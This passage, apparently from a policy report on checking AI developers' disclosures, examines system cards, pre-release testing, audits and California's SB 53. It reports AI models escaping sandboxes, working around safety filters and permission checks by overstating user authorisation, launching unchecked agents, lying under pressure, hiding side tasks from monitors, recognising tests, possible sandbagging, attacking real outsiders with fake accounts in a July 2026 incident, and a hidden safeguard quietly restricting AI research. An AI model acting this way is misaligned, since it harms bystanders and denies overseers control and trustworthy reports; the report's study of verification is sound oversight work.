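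People who work on an undeclared run may also report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology, and the AI Office already has its reporting tool. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are. A covert network of 130 sites would need technicians, electricians and willing hosts. A large company could keep far more people unaware of an extra run inside a known data centre, since most of its staff would have no reason to ask what the chips were doing.

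### What an official could use now

The table shows which claims each method can support and how far it has been developed.

| Method | The reported run took place | The data are as described | There was no unreported run | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's own figures | Weak support | No | No | Usable now |
| Invoices and purchase records | Sets an upper limit on compute | No | No | Usable now |
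| Satellite images | Sets a rough upper limit | No | May reveal an undisclosed data centre | In use |
| Repeating random segments | Yes | Yes, apart from small additions | No | Tested on a model with 124 million parameters |
| Signed records (AIBoMGen) | Yes, on the platform | Identifies the files, not their contents | No | Prototype on one computer |
| Signed steps with repeats (*Training Witnesses*) | Yes | Yes, for particular texts | No | Tested on models up to 2 billion parameters |
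| Chip receipts (FlexHEG) | Yes, including FLOP | Identifies the files, not their contents | Yes, on chips that have the system | Design only |
| Power meter on a data centre | Shows activity that resembles training | No | Helps at that site | Simulation |
| Chip directory and inspections | Helps if chips save hashes | Helps if chips save hashes | Yes, with a calculated probability | Proposal |
| Searching electricity data | No | No | Yes, with a calculated probability | Calculations; utilities use it against theft |

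The AI Office can already ask a developer how many chip-days it used, by type of chip. To check the answer, it could start by requesting the developer's cloud bills under Article 91. These bills are ordinary business documents, so they would reveal little about how the developer trains its models.

Repeating segments of a training run would require more preparation. The technical file describes a run but does not have to include saved copies of the model or the order of its data, so a developer could delete both after training and still have a complete file. If the Commission wanted the option of repeating part of a run, it would have to tell developers before training started to keep both, because nobody can create an honest record of the intermediate steps afterwards without repeating the training.

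## What model cards and system cards reveal and leave out

An official who repeats parts of a training run can confirm how a developer made a model, but learns little about how the model behaves. Developers describe behaviour in model cards and system cards, and the longest system cards now exceed 200 pages. Most of those pages report tests of dangerous skills, safeguards, and what the model does when it works with little supervision, and very few cover training.

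### Two cards from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. Each company published one card covering both of its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it.

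Anthropic discloses little about how it trained Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training section of their system card and those of earlier cards. The previous card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, devotes about one page to training data and process, much of it about web crawling. Anthropic says its crawler follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and does not access password-protected pages. The company mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but not what it filtered out. About training after pretraining, it says only that it aimed to give the model the values in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The card's contents list has no entry for compute or energy.

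OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a single section on data and training, followed by sections on internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, the equivalent section starts on page 6 and the next starts on page 7, while the chapter on how well people can monitor the model runs from page 43 to page 70. As in Anthropic's cards, compute and energy have no section of their own. The EU requires both figures in a technical file that only officials can ask to see.

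The two companies are much more specific about dangerous capabilities. The table shows OpenAI's ratings, listed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and Anthropic's decisions on its own thresholds.

| Capability | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Below the CB-2 threshold | High | High |
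| Speeding up AI research | Below the threshold | High | Below High |
| Cybersecurity | A chapter of test results | Critical | Critical |

Anthropic's September card defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that a model rated Critical for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections because of that rating. Each company writes its own definitions and decides whether a model meets them, so the two sets of ratings do not form a single scale.

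The cards also cover safeguards and the model's conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's sections on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on protections that operate during use. Anthropic's card has sections on reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), honesty, and attempts to get out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

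### From a biology exercise to a risk rating

One exercise in the Mythos 5.2 card shows how a developer gets from a test to a rating. Teams used the model on a 16-hour research task, and graders scored their reports. Some participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and others on one about rare-earth elements. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so Anthropic probably chose them as a safer substitute for dangerous work.

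According to the passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the length of the task. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

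But the plans were weak. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but a poor judge of what is new and which technical details matter, so it kept the model below CB-2. This fits the threshold's definition, since someone who needs a rare expert mainly needs that kind of judgement.

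The evidence for the decision has gaps. No comparison group worked without the model, so the graders and participants were guessing what people could have done without it. Teams also reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, so the exercise may have understated what a well-equipped team could do. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He calls such ratings "a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and makes a judgement.

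Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's judgement on AI research and thinks the model should have triggered the threshold for this risk. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The dispute is partly about what the threshold means, which more test results would not settle.

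A developer can also decide that an awkward result does not count. In September Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, using a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. The score fell within the range the company associates with a higher level of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and because scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. Both reasons are sound, but if Anthropic sets aside high scores and accepts low ones, the test can only count as evidence of low risk. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion on tens of thousands of real people, so a better test is possible, though it would be slower and more expensive. Anthropic did at least publish the result, so readers can dispute how it was classed.

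### What only a test can show

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so a training-run report would list the same compute, data and electricity for both. But the two versions could give quite different answers to a stranger who asks for help with a cyberattack, and only testing each version would show how much the answers differ.

Tests can also reveal changes in behavior between models that a compute total or a list of data sources could not. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used files or login details from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

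Some of the evidence comes from real work instead of tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The company says these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, so the number of completions matters as much as the rate.

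The same card reports several unflattering findings. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false if the harm seemed small. It was also among the best of Anthropic's models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Such admissions make a card more credible, but readers still cannot know what the company left out.

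A card can also reveal a company's own policy. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed a safeguard that applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Users could not see when it was active. AI researchers objected that it could have quietly damaged their work, and the programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over a policy "tucked away" in the card. Anthropic apologised, promised to make the safeguard visible, and revised the card two days after publishing it. Without the card, researchers would have had to infer the safeguard from odd answers.

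### When a test finds nothing

A good test can show that a model has a skill, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because performance depends on the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts the model is given. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model, and if they do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer network in 1% of attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This assumes that one attempt does not affect the next and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Recognizing success is usually easy in hacking and much harder in biology.

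When a model fails a test, developers can make the result more informative by testing a helpful-only version, so that refusals do not hide a skill, by giving the model better tools, or by hiring specialists to work with it. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic's September card has a section on sandbagging, and the company's monitoring found no instance of it. This does not rule out sandbagging, because the monitoring could also have missed it.

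A card also describes only what a model can do with the tools available when the card was written. If attackers later find better tools, the model becomes more dangerous even though its parameters and card stay the same.

Tests of good behaviour have a similar limit. OpenAI wrote in its amendment to the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the tests that found no failures against the failures that remained, the signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

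### Details that a reader needs

To judge a test result, a reader needs to know roughly what the testers did: which version of the model they used, what tools it had, how many attempts they allowed, who did the grading and how uncertain the score is. Cards often leave out some of this, and developers have legitimate reasons to withhold part of it. A full set of questions about making pathogens could help someone make one, and a published test may end up in the next model's training data.

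Other omissions are harder to justify. In the same amendment, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training. It also explained how one test related to the training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. That test checked whether the model, while struggling with a difficult hacking problem, would take a planted opportunity to misbehave, known as a honeypot. If a developer trains a model on situations like those in a test, a good result may show only that the model learned to behave well in those situations. Readers of the original card could not fully judge whether this was the case. Including the missing detail would have taken a sentence or two and given rivals almost nothing.

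The version tested matters for the same reason. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for some tests and Fable 5.1 for others, and each section of the card specifies which. Two days after publishing its June card, the company corrected charts in three sections that used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". In the September card, the scores for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so two models may appear side by side even though one had better tools or more attempts.

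Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself. Outside evaluators also tested the model, and METR's findings on AI research agreed with Anthropic's, but readers mostly have to trust that Anthropic did the work well and reported it fairly.

Length can make cards harder to use. Mowshowitz writes that many things in the GPT-6.2 card need to be there in case something goes wrong, but look exactly as one would expect. A long card gives the developer a record to point to after an accident, but a customer or journalist has to search it for the few new findings. The hidden safeguard described in the Fable 5 card caused an outcry because some people read far enough to find it.

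### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's conduct work best if it behaves as it would in real use, but recent models often work out that they may be in a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model's work. Both companies search their models' written reasoning for signs of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

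Test results could understate how often a model breaks rules in real use if the model behaves better on tasks it classifies as tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 96% of tests, testers will see the rule broken in only 0.4% of them. If it misclassifies 20% of real tasks as tests, it will break the rule in 8% of real tasks, twenty times the rate seen in testing.

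Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave identically either way. To interpret the 96%, a reader would want to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, and whether it behaves differently when it doesn't. Testers can separately examine the tests in which the model voiced no suspicion, but there would be only 40 of these in every 1,000, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests without writing so.

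A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer, who had no part in the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

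Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They have a strong case against excusing a simulated attack on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt, because in July the model used that same reasoning about a real person.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic's training may have improved, or newer models may be better at noticing an evaluation. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Both explanations could be partly true, and the rates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

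Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic monitored real internal use of Mythos 5.1, which is more realistic than a simulation but covers only what employees ask for, and few of them will ask for help with a crime. Anthropic also studies the model's internal calculations, which may show that it represents a situation as a possible test even when its written output doesn't mention this.

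### What the Transparency Index found

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, giving one point for each of 100 pieces of information a company made public. These cover how a model is made, the model itself, and how it is distributed and used. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about topics such as training data, training compute, how people use the models after release, and what effects the models have.

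The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much the companies changed. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators between the two editions, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. They also graded a different set of companies, and the two lowest scorers were both new to the index in 2025. The other 11 averaged about 46, so the arrival of these two explains less than a third of the fall. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the new indicators, but some companies, such as AI21, certainly disclosed less than before.

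A company earns a point for disclosing a test whether the result is reassuring or alarming, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. Each point also counts equally, although a customer choosing a model for a hospital might care far more about one missing safety test than about ten indicators on data collection.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the index does not yet cover the training-data summaries that large companies began to publish in July 2026. These summaries should raise scores on training data a little, but they would not raise scores on compute, which the EU template does not include.

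### Late and missing documents

The value of a card also depends on when it appears. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying it considered the first version experimental, although people outside the company were already using it. The card was short, and outside experts complained that it gave few details of safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google denied this.

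Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 with a model card but no technical report like the one for Llama 3. The card listed 7.38 million GPU-hours in total, and about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Each model has 17 billion active parameters, so the standard formula puts training compute at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. However, Meta described its assessments of weapons and cyberattack risks in general terms and gave no scores. It also advertised Maverick's high rank on a public leaderboard, which it had achieved with an experimental chat version different from the one people could download.

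The leading companies have since begun to publish more promptly. OpenAI released its safety overview and system card for GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the model, and the GPT-6.2 card also came out on release day. Mowshowitz published his review of the Mythos 5.2 card two days after the launch. California's SB 53 has required a report at release since January 2026, which gives slower companies a reason to catch up. But the law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so a company might still argue that an "experimental" release needs no report.

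Developers can also leave individual versions of a model undocumented. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. If a more capable version has no results of its own, readers have to guess how far the standard version's results apply to it.

Cards also cover model behaviour better than they used to. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cards have long chapters on monitoring, deception and test recognition, which Google and Meta hardly touched in their first documents for Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. Disclosure of inputs has not improved as much. Readers can easily estimate Llama 4 Scout's training compute from its card, but *Behold Mythos!* listed even the parameter counts of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

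## How claims in model documentation are checked

A system card contains measurements, such as a score on a hacking test, judgements, such as "low risk", and statements about what the company did, such as that it followed its own safety policy. Outsiders can test a model before release, repeat tests afterwards, or audit the developer. They can also rely on laws that punish false statements and protect employees who report them. Each method draws on different evidence, so a claim that passes one check can still be wrong.

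### Testing before release

Before release, only the developer has the model, so outside testers depend on its cooperation. AISI gets early access, and its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that as a trusted testing partner the institute can also switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. This lets it measure what the model can do without those filters. AISI still needs developers' permission to run these tests, although its funding comes from the British government.

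AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

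| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, which is hard to attribute to luck. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. The conditions are a bigger source of doubt, and more runs under the same conditions would not reduce it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

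According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or, given only a goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so results on it are much better evidence of the second ability than of the first.

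OpenAI's rating was also easy to check because it had already rated its own models as dangerous, so AISI only needed to see them get into the network. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as harmless, the model's failure to get in would have supported that rating much less.

Private evaluators also test models before release, and the developer is usually their customer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both these results and AISI's show that the newer model is much better at hacking, but a reader who saw only AISI's perfect score might think that no harder tasks remained. Zero Energy can't distinguish between models that always succeed, so AISI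 will need a harder test to measure further progress. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, and Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive as saying it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

A pre-release test result applies only to the version tested. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Even small changes between testing and release can matter. After publishing its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which it says was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. Safeguards can also change late, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

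Readers may also have to wait for an outside tester's account. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's conduct before the model's release on 3 September but did not publish *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) until 28 September. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked outside targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The Zero Energy result followed on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's.

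Testers can also lose capacity when developers most need them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in July and resumed most work only around the start of October. GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause.

### One incident, two analyses

The July incident began with a routine test in which AISI had given models open internet access. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations that had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not do it in any of their 44 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

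AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Each was partly examining its own work and had a reason to blame the other's. Anthropic had trained the model. AISI had designed the test, and it acknowledged that it had not told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the model to treat the task as one it could not solve within the rules.

Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst run in detail and then covers the other eight, so it gives a fuller picture of what the model did in July. A company's criticism of its own product is fairly credible because it gains little from exaggerating the fault.

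AISI concentrated on the worst run, in which Mythos 5 had described its human target as simulated. This might have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which a simple mistake about who the target was can't easily explain.

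They then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was confined to one model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including the newer Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer. The comparison relied on AISI's access to the complete written reasoning of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic could not easily have made it alone. The GPT-6 Astra figure is the hardest to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

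The two analyses were separate but not fully independent. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and the two groups discussed their findings as they worked. Both concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way towards whatever let it finish the task, but they drew largely on the same evidence. AISI has shared the transcripts with METR, which will review them separately.

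The two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models attack less often, because these models also recognise tests more often. AISI did not have access to the information that might settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks at the expense of caution, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic has that information, and could also train versions of a model with and without a suspected cause and compare them. AISI (2026) tried to learn how failures of alignment contributed to the incident. It could establish what the model did and, in part, what influenced it, but could not check what training had rewarded.

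### Repeating tests after release

Once a model is public, anyone can test it at their own expense without asking the developer. Running the model can be fairly cheap. A dozen attempts at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would come to about $2,000. Building a test as good as Zero Energy costs far more. Developers often keep their own test questions secret, so an outsider has to write a similar test and can't tell whether a different score comes from the model or the questions.

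The public version of a model also has its safeguards on, so a hacking test would mainly show how well those safeguards work. AISI says its Zero Energy results do not reflect this. A card may make claims about both the model's underlying skill and its safeguards. Trusted partners who test with the filters off are best placed to check the skill, while the public can check the safeguards, including changes the developer made too late for outside testers to see.

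Checking a reported rate of bad behaviour can take many scenarios. Suppose a developer reports that a model breaks a rule in 3.1% of scenarios, the figure in Anthropic's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2. An outsider tries 100 similar scenarios and sees six violations. A true rate of 3.1% would produce six or more about 9% of the time, so the outsider has no good reason to accuse the developer of misreporting. Sixty violations in 1,000 scenarios would cast real doubt on the figure, because chance alone would almost never produce that many.

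A closed model can also change between tests, since the developer runs it on its own computers and can update it or its safeguards. A tester whose result differs from the model card's may be using a different version. Testers can avoid this problem with an open model by downloading a copy and keeping it. If a tester reproduces the card's result on the released version, readers no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone, though another tester may later get the model to do something worse.

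### Audits of the developer

Some claims are about the company's conduct, such as a developer's statement that it monitored its staff's use of a model and found few problems. Nobody can check such a claim by using the model. An auditor needs the monitoring logs, the full list of tests (including those the company left out of the model card), the unreleased versions, and access to staff who can explain what happened. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to keep the original for five years, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

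Anthropic arranged something close to an audit after four incidents separate from AISI's. In tests built by an outside partner, Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched its records for other cases and used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic also agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

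An outside investigator is useful here because the company's own search had weaknesses. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misconduct that left no such signs. The second relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. An AI reviewer might accept the same reasoning. METR could read a sample of transcripts that the scan had cleared, which no outsider could do without an agreement like this one.

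In the United States, audits of this kind are about to become more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The companies made these voluntary commitments in an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. Until a common standard exists, clean reports on different companies will be hard to compare.

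The companies hire these auditors, so an auditor that is too critical could lose a client. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor or setting the scope of the work. The scope matters as much as the auditor's independence. If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own procedures, the company can pass by following weak ones. The auditor has to compare a card with the underlying records to establish that it is accurate, and establishing that a risk rating is sensible also requires experts who can dispute it.

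### California's "trust but verify" law

SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that a legislature may lock in bad rules if it acts early, but waiting leaves people unprotected. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their practices and disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about their risks and how well their practices work. The evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

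So far California has developed the "trust" half of "trust but verify" more fully. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but SB 53 sets no minimum amount of outside testing. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also note that the state still has to decide how detailed company frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

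The state will have to find some of the few people who can do this work. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group OpenAI.

In the meantime, verification depends heavily on the law's ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

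The ban covers only part of a system card. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The ban would therefore usually not cover an inflated score on a programming test. The good-faith exception also makes judgements hard to challenge. A prosecutor could use a company's records to prove that it never ran a test it reported, but a company that ran a weak test and sincerely concluded that the risk was low would probably have broken no law.

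A similar difficulty arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI had rated the programming model High for cybersecurity. The company denied the violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, so testing the model could not have settled the dispute.

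### Employees who know more

A prosecutor usually needs someone to point out where a document is false, and employees are the most likely to know. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing risks from frontier models when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on it.

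If a company punishes such an employee and is sued for it, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The rule is strong because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. But according to Nelson Mullins, the protection is for employees with risk-related work. An engineer who prepares training data and notices that the card describes it wrongly might not qualify, though a colleague on the safety team would.

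Relying on whistleblowers requires little from the state, since the employees take most of the risk. They can also reveal things no tester would think to look for, such as a test result that managers decided to leave out. However, the absence of complaints is poor evidence that a document is accurate, because staff may have missed an error or kept quiet about it.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about training

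The table compares the four routes.

| Route | Access the checker needs | Who usually pays | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The unreleased model, preferably with safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | A government or the developer | That version behaved as reported under the test conditions |
| Repeating tests after release | The public product or a downloaded copy | The tester | Someone other than the developer got a similar result on the released version |
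| Audit | Internal records, staff and unreleased versions | The developer | The document matches the records, or the company followed its procedures, depending on the scope |
| Legal duties and whistleblowers | Internal evidence from employees or an investigation | The state, with employees bearing much of the risk | Very little, since silence may mean only that nobody came forward |

Claims about behaviour are in one respect much easier to check than compute, data or energy figures, because a tester who doubts a result can test the released model again later with better tools. The training run is already over, and an official can repeat segments of it only if the developer kept the right files. An outsider can't repeat any of it.

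Outsiders cannot check a claim by testing the released model if the card describes a version that only the company can use. Meta advertised a leaderboard rank for Llama 4 Maverick based on an experimental version, and people who downloaded the released model could not use it to check whether that version deserved the rank. Testing is also not enough when a claim about behaviour rests on a claim about training. Talking to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would not have shown how often scoring code was given its written reasoning during training. Someone would have had to examine the training logs, which requires the same access as checking a compute figure.

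Compute figures have the advantage of a correct answer, which ratings such as "low risk" lack. Once officials agree on what to count, a training run either exceeded 10^25 FLOP or it did not. By contrast, a checker with every log and transcript at Anthropic could confirm each test result behind Mythos 5.2's rating on AI research and still disagree with the company about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

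## Whether to require reports before release, and who should see them

Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model. By then training is over, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months, and outside testers may have had only a few days with it. Earlier reports would give officials more time, but they would also contain commercial secrets, details useful to an attacker, and forecasts that may be wrong. It is therefore hard to decide when to require a report without also deciding who should read it.

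### What officials could do with early notice

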